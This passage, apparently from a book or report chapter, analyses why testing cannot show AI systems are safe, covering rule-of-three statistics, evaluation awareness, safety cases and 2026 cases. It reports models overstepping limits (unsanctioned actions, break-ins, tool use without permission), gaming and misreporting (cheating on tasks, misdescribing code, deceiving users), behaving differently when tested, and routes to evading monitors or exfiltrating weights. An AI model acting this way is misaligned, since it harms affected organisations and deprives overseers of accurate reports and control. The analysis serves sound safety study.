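Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a series of independent tests produces no failures, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of the 300 patients in a drug trial dies, for example, the true death rate could still be as high as 1%.

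For the coding agent, the limit is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At 10 million tasks a day, that allows up to 1,000 seriously harmful actions a day. The agent may be far better than this, but the company would need a much longer run to show it.

| Clean tasks | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harmful actions this allows | Time at the agent's normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 a day | 4 minutes |
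| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 a day | 7 hours |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 a day | 3 days |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 10 a year | 110 days |

Running 30 million short tasks might be affordable. But the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated company network cost $168, and at that price 30 million runs would cost about $5 billion. Someone would also have to check every run for harm.

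Testing is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs in the AISI evaluation that led to attacks on real organisations. Those nine failures revealed a serious problem, at least under those test conditions. If there had been no failures in the 43 runs, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 7%.

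### Failures too rare to test for

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered whether testing could measure the reliability of software that people's lives depend on, such as the programs that fly an airliner. To show that such a program fails no more than once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could measure reliability at that level by testing.

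Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what an assessor should believe after a test. If she starts with no strong opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, she should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To finish the same test expecting a million hours without failure, she must have expected nearly that many before it began. Most of her confidence would then come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the program works.

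One solution is to rely less on the software. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computerised system for shutting down the reactor in an emergency, and a separate hard-wired system in case the computers fail. Its designers could therefore aim for the computers to fail in at most one in 10,000 emergencies, a rate that 30,000 tests without a failure would support.

### Predicting rare failures from near misses

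Another solution is to look at how close a model comes to failing. A model might give a harmful answer to the same request only once in a million tries. Researchers can often calculate that probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate these probabilities for a modest number of requests and study how the highest ones rise as they add more requests.

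Suppose the worst of 10 requests has a 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst of 100 has a 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> chance, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10<sup>4</sup> chance. The exponent halves each time the number of requests rises tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A company that tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but it could use this trend to predict harmful answers after release. Engineers use similar statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels.

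Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is impressive for such a small sample, but a tenfold error can easily reverse a release decision. The method also assumes that later requests will resemble the sample and that the pattern found in the sample will continue as the number of requests grows.

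Other researchers want to produce examples of a rare behaviour efficiently, so that they can study it without reading millions of transcripts. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to do this. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which trains on real examples sampled from the original model. Collecting enough of those examples requires the long search that researchers hoped to avoid.

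Red teams, which hunt for requests that make a model misbehave, can find rare failures much faster. But as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains, they try to provoke or amplify misbehaviour. Their success rate therefore doesn't show how often ordinary customers would encounter it.

### When the test differs from real use

The rule of three applies only if the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones. Suppose one real task in 1,000, or 10,000 a day, involves an old type of database that the company left out of its test. If the agent wipes the database in half of those tasks, it will do serious harm 5,000 times a day, five times the supposed upper limit.

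Developers can reduce this problem by testing a model in situations that closely resemble its real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes one such method from 2026, Deployment Simulation. But the method's developers note that direct testing can't measure sufficiently rare behaviours.

The tasks may also be less varied than their number suggests. If the company wrote 300 tasks and ran each one 100 times, it may have learned little more than it would from 300 runs, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 100. Failures can be connected in real use too, as when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

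A company can learn little from a system's average failure rate about the danger posed by attackers, because they don't pick requests at random. If a forbidden request gets past the safeguards once in 10,000 attempts, a criminal whose program makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If he succeeds, he can publish the wording that worked.

Strictly speaking, each update to the agent also restarts the count, because nobody has tested the new version. A run long enough to support a limit of ten harmful actions a year would take 110 days at the agent's normal pace, and few companies go that long without changing a product. After a small change, most of the old evidence probably still applies, but an engineer has to judge how much.

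A company can count only the failures it notices. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins by its Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff found a fourth case among them in August while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The second search is much better evidence, but the first shows how a company can miss a failure and believe the run was clean.

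### Models that recognise a test

Tests may not show how an AI model behaves elsewhere if the model has **evaluation awareness**, the ability to recognise a test. Speed cameras have a similar weakness, because many drivers slow down when they see one. A police force that measured speeds only at cameras would learn accurately how people drive past cameras, but taking more readings there wouldn't improve its picture of how they drive elsewhere.

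Anthropic uses its models' internal activity to measure how much their awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice that mattered. A score of 6 or more means that the judge could connect the awareness to something specific the model did. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

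cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in size or in direction. The direction isn't obvious. A model might behave better because it thinks people are watching. But it might also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, and in the four cases that Anthropic investigated, Claude had instructions saying that it was in a simulation.

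*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. peralice gave the model a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

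peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison used one unusual task. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. The model had also done remarkably well on a wider set of such traps, cheating in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating. But some of the runs that looked like grading errors turned out to be cases where the model had misdescribed its own code, and it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw.

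If the coding agent recognised 43% of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, only about 17,100 of its 30,000 tasks would count as evidence. The limit would rise to 1 in 5,700, or about 1,750 harmful actions a day. This assumes it recognised tests at random. If it recognised every test that gave it a chance to do serious harm, the company would learn nothing about serious harm in real use, however many tests it ran.

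Developers can respond by making tests more realistic and by watching for signs that a model recognises them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now recommends tracking whether models recognise tests, with specific thresholds for blocking. But Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its own measures of evaluation awareness imperfect. A low reading could therefore mean that a model rarely recognises tests, or that researchers have failed to detect when it does.

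### From a test result to an argument

A developer who can't rely on tests alone can combine them with other evidence in a safety case, which uses all of the evidence to argue for a claim about the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so the claim usually rests on the acceptable-risk account of safety.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that safety cases come from older industries. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that each operator present a safety case to the regulator. Operators would have to explain why their own platforms were safe, not only show that they had followed general rules.

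Splitting a claim into parts can make it much easier to test. Suppose the coding agent's company wants to show that the agent destroys at most one database a day. Testing the whole system would take 30 million tasks in which no database is destroyed. If a separate program blocks dangerous commands, the company could instead use 30,000 tasks without a dangerous command to show that the agent issues one at most once in 10,000 tasks, and 3,000 successful blocks to show that the program misses at most one dangerous command in 1,000.

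1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

This is one database a day, based on 33,000 trials instead of 30 million. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

But the multiplication is valid only if the agent's dangerous commands are no harder to block than the ones in the test. The agent may go wrong mostly when a command is long and confusing, which is also when the blocking program is most likely to miss it. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to systems that run several versions of a program in case one fails. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests. Several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have by chance.

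A safety case can't remove this problem, but the company can use one to state and defend the assumption. For example, it might collect real commands that the agent gets wrong and test the blocking program on them.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic uses. It assesses whether such a model might use its access to an organisation's systems to cause a catastrophe, now or through its effect on later models.

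Anthropic counts what a model is doing as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for instance as unethical or illegal. Honest mistakes don't count. The company describes eight ways that misalignment could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, escaping with a copy of the model's own weights, and interfering with government decisions.

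*making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a blog post, explains the structure of the report's argument. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, possible unknown misalignment that is pervasive (appearing in many situations), and possible unknown misalignment that is context-dependent (appearing only in particular situations that tests could miss). For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that Anthropic's protections would fail to prevent.

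| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Covered jointly with harm | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

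Most of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in the tests that produced this evidence.

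Claim 1 matters because Anthropic often treats finding no evidence of misalignment as evidence that there is none. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden tendency. If its checks would catch such a tendency 90% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the model could hide the tendency so well that the checks would catch it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

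**Claim 2** is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but thinks they were mainly trying too hard to complete their tasks. It admits that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. It also admits that, at the time of the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. It published its assessment of those actions two months later, in October.

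Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It has not seen such misalignment in similar earlier models. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to notice. Anthropic also thinks that its normal training is unlikely to produce this kind of misalignment and that its tests would probably reveal it. The blog post calls the second reason weak, and Anthropic became less confident in it after the Hugging Face attack. The four reasons are more convincing together, but less so than four independent reasons would be, because several assume that the misbehaviour would be visible.

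Anthropic is less confident about Claim 4, which covers context-dependent misalignment. It offers similar reasons and adds that current models probably couldn't complete all the steps a catastrophe would require. thezvi points out that a model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness would then help the model behave well in the tests Anthropic relies on.

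Claim 5 is that Anthropic's protections would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible harm, the company argues that a model would need many attempts, that monitors could see many of them and would notice at least one, and that staff would then stop the rest. If a model made 20 attempts and the monitors had an independent 10% chance of noticing each, they would have an 88% chance of noticing at least one. But if the monitors missed one attempt because of a blind spot, they might miss all 20. thezvi cites the roughly 141,000 test runs in which Claude had unintended internet access that Anthropic did not notice until it looked back after the events at OpenAI.

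Anthropic is least sure of Claim 6, that its protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees even with this, because a company that had failed to notice the misalignment would be unlikely to prevent the harm. This seems right, so the low estimate for this kind of misalignment depends mostly on Claim 3.

Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient. In his blog post, thezvi reads the argument for this as little more than Anthropic having tried its best to think of others. He adds that good answers to eight known dangers are weak evidence about an unexpected one, because Anthropic prepared its answers with those eight in mind. He would also add unintended damage to the list, which was most of what he saw in the events at OpenAI.

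Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low, because it would be hard to plant without Anthropic noticing and few people would have a motive to try. But an attacker who wanted control of a powerful model might well have a motive.

From these claims, Anthropic concludes that the risk from naturally arising misalignment through the eight routes is very low, but it raises its rating to "low" because of the uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the overall rating was "very low" in February. Anthropic also lists four limitations, each of which would weaken the argument. Its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and context-dependent misalignment may be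 more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Stronger covert abilities or more frequent test recognition could also make the supporting tests look better than they should.

### Whether the argument is only opinion

Critics object that so much of this depends on expert judgement. The blog post calls many of Anthropic's arguments "hand-wavy". thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides its ratings by "vibes", although he thinks most of the decisions are good. In November he tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low, but neither he nor Anthropic can point to a number that would have made it "moderate".

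OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express, and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. A developer therefore can't assume that the next model will fail in the same ways as the last.

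Supporters of written safety arguments can reply that judgement was always necessary. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that a short test can't by itself justify confidence that failures are very rare, so anyone who has that confidence must be relying on something else too. A company that only announces a pass has also relied on somebody's judgement, but outsiders can't see where. A written argument lets them find the step they doubt. thezvi could challenge the claim about monitoring because Anthropic had set it out separately. He says the reports have persuaded him despite his early scepticism, because they contain so much that the company didn't have to disclose.

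Outside reviewers can also disagree with the developer. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot version of its misalignment argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

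Writing down an argument that a system is safe doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it properly. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had failed to identify the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe.

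A reviewer needs enough information to find a mistake, and the developer has to be willing to change its conclusion. thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objection in its report and then leaves the conclusion as it was. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against the underlying data. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review or redact it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions.

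## How meeting the criteria gets mistaken for being safe

A safety finding usually starts with conditions attached. METR's reviewers explained that their review covered only certain models, certain dangers and the evidence Anthropic was willing to share. Someone who hears about the review second-hand may remember only that experts looked at the models and were satisfied. People misread release test results in the same way, and developers' own wording sometimes encourages this.

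### Thresholds and lists

A model below a capability threshold can still cause harm, but people often assume it is harmless. OpenAI made this mistake more likely by writing that its earlier models "were safe to deploy". It meant only with respect to the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks, but a reader can easily repeat the phrase without that restriction.

A model can stay below a risk threshold and still be dangerous, because the threshold was set to catch other harms. OpenAI set its thresholds with thousands of deaths in mind, so a model could persuade dozens of people to stop taking their heart medicine without coming near any of those thresholds.

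Danger also doesn't rise suddenly at the threshold. If a rule requires extra safeguards for models that score 80 or more on some test, a model that scores 79 is exempt even though it is almost as dangerous. Every rule with a cut-off has this effect, which does little harm as long as nobody takes a score of 79 to mean there is no danger.

People make a similar mistake when they conclude that a developer has checked every danger there is because it has checked every danger on its list. Anthropic comes close to this inference in its August 2026 Risk Report when it claims that its list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient, and thezvi objects to reasoning as if "ruling these out rules out everything else too".

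The Risk Report concentrates on misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks are not among its core subjects. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but finds the omission odd. It looks odder because Claude models broke into the computers of three outside organisations during Anthropic's tests. A reader who took the report's ratings as covering all the harm these models might do would have missed a kind of harm that had already happened.

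Even a danger on the list can get through. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with the company's contractors. Throughout that time, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it had a safeguard against this danger. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's risk report, Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, though to no higher than "low".

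### Good scores

Doing well on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models, also doesn't prove that a system is safe. The blogger peralice briefly inferred from benchmark results that Fable 5.2 was safe, then found that the model cheated much more when nothing suggested a benchmark.

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined a more general weakness of such scores. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one score. They then calculated how closely the models' results on "safety" benchmarks followed this score. Many followed it closely, including a test of truthfulness that asks about popular misconceptions, where models did better largely because they knew more. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge that could help somebody make weapons,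 where a safe model is one that knows little.

A developer could announce an advance in safety without having done any work on safety, because a more capable model may score higher on safety tests. Similarly, if a school measured its pupils' honesty with long written dilemmas, good readers would get higher marks, so better reading lessons would make the pupils appear more honest.

The improvement may still be real, since a model that knows more facts will mislead fewer people about them. Ren and colleagues showed only that some of these gains would have come anyway as models became more capable. But a developer who reports such a gain as progress in safety leaves out the other effects of the added capability, which may include a better grasp of how to do harm.

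A newer model can be better at its work than earlier models and still be worse in ways that matter for safety. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release, gave up on difficult tasks less often than its predecessors but was less honest about what it had done.

Some tests have also stopped being informative because the models do too well on them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have "saturated", meaning scores are close to the maximum, so the tests can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the blog post.

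### Rivals and laws

People also argue that a system must be safe because it is no worse than its rivals. The US government restricted Fable 5 after Amazon found a way around its safeguards. Techzine argued in an opinion piece that the weakness was trivial, partly because less capable models such as Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, could find the same security holes.

If that is right, restricting Fable 5 protected people from very little. But it would show only that several products had the same fault, not that Fable 5 was safe.

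thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the defence from low marginal risk as "because you should see the other guy". Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same, as GovAI explains. That promise is useful if at least one competitor has good protections. If they are all poor, Anthropic could keep it without making anyone much safer.

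Obeying the law can be just as misleading. A reader who sees the European code's phrase "similarly safe or safer" in OpenAI's document for regulators might think a regulator had found the model safe. The phrase only compares the model with another one, and both could be dangerous.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a good reason not to equate compliance with safety. In a reply reproduced by thezvi, he says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's law on advanced AI than the one that passed. The company can therefore comply fully with a law that requires less than it thinks the law should. Amodei also defends Anthropic's decision to keep its legal compliance framework separate from its safety policy, saying the company needs the flexibility. Keeping them separate amounts to accepting that obeying the law and controlling the danger are different tasks.

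The law also leaves much of the checking to the companies. Requirements for independent audits are developing slowly, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that organisations such as METR still get access only if a company's policy allows it.

### Three cases from 2026

Whether a system meets its criteria and whether its risk is acceptable are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. The table shows where three cases from 2026 fall. For Anthropic's July models, "criteria met" means they stayed below the company's threshold for automated research.

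| | Risk acceptable | Risk not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | Anthropic would put both its July models and Fable 5 here | Fable 5 at its first release, if the US government was right about the danger |
| Criteria not met | Anthropic's July models, if METR's suspicion about the threshold is right | GPT-6.1 Astra, if its faults were dangerous and not only annoying |

Every placement is open to dispute. In the first case people disagree mainly about the row, and in the other two about the column.

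### Anthropic's July models

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true, because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

The threshold is two years of progress in one, measured against the earlier pace. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic crossed it, the company planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one.) In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures.

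That is less than 2, so Anthropic's statement was literally true. But a company at 1.97 times the old pace is only about 11 days of progress a year short of the threshold, and METR can't measure the pace nearly that precisely. Its best guess for October was a factor of about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. So nobody could tell from the speed alone whether the models were above or below the threshold, and Anthropic's rule had no special provision for a result this close.

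Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, drew a firmer conclusion from the evidence than her colleagues did in their review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her as saying that it looks as if Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But she was writing in November, and the review concerned July.

Other people think METR's estimate is too high. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that part of the apparent acceleration came from one unusually large training run, which would have produced a single jump in ability. On his reading of the test scores, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the scores.

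Outsiders can't settle this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much", and mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. These are good reasons to trust the estimate less, but they don't show that it is too high or too low.

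Anthropic's August Risk Report also lists two changes to the thresholds themselves since the previous report. On 26 May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It also revised the threshold for automated research, in a policy that took effect on 8 July, one week before the date of the Risk Report's assessment of the models.

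Nothing suggests that Anthropic made these revisions to let a particular model pass. thezvi finds the new wording on research harder to follow but acceptable. He is more worried about the new wording on weapons, which now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, because a model might help a weapons programme in other ways. A model that falls below one of the new thresholds is no less dangerous than it was under the old wording.

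In November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its filing with the US securities regulator first warned investors that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November the wording had changed to "has met", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Rodriguez adds that Anthropic based this claim on its current pace as well as on future models, and was still evaluating the implications.

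Anthropic then announced on the eve of the share sale that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll, which cites the Financial Times. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised, after METR's report, to publish the company's own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

So the July models probably belong in the left-hand column of the table, but only for catastrophes caused by automated research, which is what METR reviewed. Their row is uncertain, and redefining the threshold or measuring progress slightly differently could change it without changing how dangerous the models were.

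### Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 as the more restricted version of Mythos 5. Amodei says in the reply reproduced by thezvi that the company first had models of this class in February and offered them only to selected partners until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. So Anthropic had met its own conditions for release.

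Amazon later found a way around the safeguards. The US government restricted exports of both Fable and Mythos, and Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks. Techzine expected it to return with a wider safety margin, which would block even some clearly harmless requests.

It is hard to tell whether the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic called the weakness minor, and Techzine agreed but acknowledged that it knew very little about the details. Techzine also repeated a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the US National Security Agency within hours. That would explain the government's alarm, but the dispute was about how much of that ability an ordinary customer could get from Fable.

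The restriction doesn't settle whether Fable 5 was safe, because it was a decision too. Officials might restrict a fairly harmless product because they are frightened or want to look tough, and they might let a dangerous one return because companies depend on it. If we treated every government decision as a verdict on safety, we would have to say that Fable 5 was safe in June, unsafe for three weeks, and then safe again.

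The case is clearer evidence of a limit in the criteria. Anthropic had waited months for better safeguards, and somebody outside the company still found a way past them soon after the release. A company can require that its own testers fail to break a safeguard before it releases a model, but it can't require that nobody will ever break it. This is true even if Anthropic applied the criterion perfectly and this weakness was trivial.

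### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and for how it told users about its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding laziness.

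thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the faults. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It would push ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

These faults make a product worse as well as more dangerous. When an agent falsely claims to have checked something, an accountant may lose an afternoon over a spreadsheet, or a patient may die because the doses in a hospital's records were wrong. Laziness mainly makes an agent less useful, but it can be dangerous when people rely on the agent to finish a job such as installing a security update.

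OpenAI's leaders described the decision both as a matter of safety and as ordinary business. Jain told reporters that the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" when it ships a model to users, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. In a television interview, chief executive Sam Altman treated the decision as a normal business one. By thezvi's account, his reason was that the model would not have been good for users. Companies often cancel disappointing products without anyone concluding that the products were unsafe.

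Combining safety and usefulness in one release threshold can hide how much safety a company has given up for usefulness. OpenAI has not published a formula, but suppose a company scored each model out of 100 for staying in scope and for persistence, and released any model that averaged at least 76. A model that scored 60 for scope and 96 for persistence would average 78 and pass. A model that scored 82 and 68 would average 75 and fail, although it is much more likely to stay within its limits. If the company instead required at least 75 for scope regardless of persistence, the first model would fail and the second would meet that requirement. The company could then decide separately whether the second model was useful enough to sell.

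Judging the two qualities together has some merit. An agent that asks permission at every step will annoy its users, who may start to approve everything without reading it or tell it never to ask. A developer that considered only scope might then make its product more dangerous in practice. But this is a reason to study how the two qualities affect each other, and outsiders could follow that more easily if the company reported each quality separately.

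People outside OpenAI drew different conclusions from the announcement. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by KBC, called it a welcome sign that the company took safety seriously, but wanted independent regulators to verify safety as well. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said it showed how much more OpenAI had to do to make its products safe. Either could be right, since rejecting a bad model shows that a company's checks can work, but also that it can build a bad model.

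The case belongs in the bottom row because OpenAI said the model missed the bar. Its column depends on how often the model exceeded its limits and what damage it could have done, but the announcement included no figures for either. The decision also gives little information about the next release. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, and Techkoll lists GPT-6.2 Astra as launched on 17 November, seven weeks later.

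### Unproved is not unsafe

It is also a mistake to call a system unsafe only because nobody has proved it safe. A walker who finds a mushroom she can't identify shouldn't eat it, but she has no reason to call it poisonous, since most mushrooms aren't.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, came close to this mistake in September 2026, when he asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails that a third party had approved. In his filing, which thezvi quotes, he complains that the companies "provide a service without fully knowing how it works" and calls it an "unacceptably risky product". Not knowing how something works doesn't by itself make the risk unacceptable. Uthmeier also cited a large number of incidents, which are much better evidence, though thezvi thinks he conflated several different problems.

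In a video about the case, Uthmeier told OpenAI to "stop calling it safe". This demand is easier to defend than the filing, because a company should stop making a claim it lacks evidence for, even if the claim is true.

METR avoided this mistake in a review it published in May. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but METR (2026) found that the report did not support this conclusion. The report relied on a small survey of how staff used the model, with answers that were hard to interpret, and counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate it completely.

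With only the report as evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But by then METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low, while calling the report's evidence inadequate. A reader who remembered only one of these judgments could wrongly conclude that the model was dangerous or that the report was sound.

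Lack of proof that something is safe can still be a good reason to avoid it. The walker leaves the mushroom alone because a wrong guess could kill her and she can easily eat something else. When the possible harm is as bad as a permanent loss of human control, a government might reasonably insist on strong evidence of safety before it allows a release. If it refuses because it doesn't know whether the system is safe, it should say so. Otherwise, when it later has good evidence that another system is dangerous, people may dismiss its warning as just another refusal for lack of proof.

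### What developers can reply

Developers can answer that they never meant their criteria to certify anything. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". Hospitals also use criteria to manage risk when they discharge patients after an operation. A patient may go home once she can walk, eat and manage her pain. The surgeon isn't promising that she will recover, but the hospital would soon run out of beds if it kept every patient until recovery was certain.

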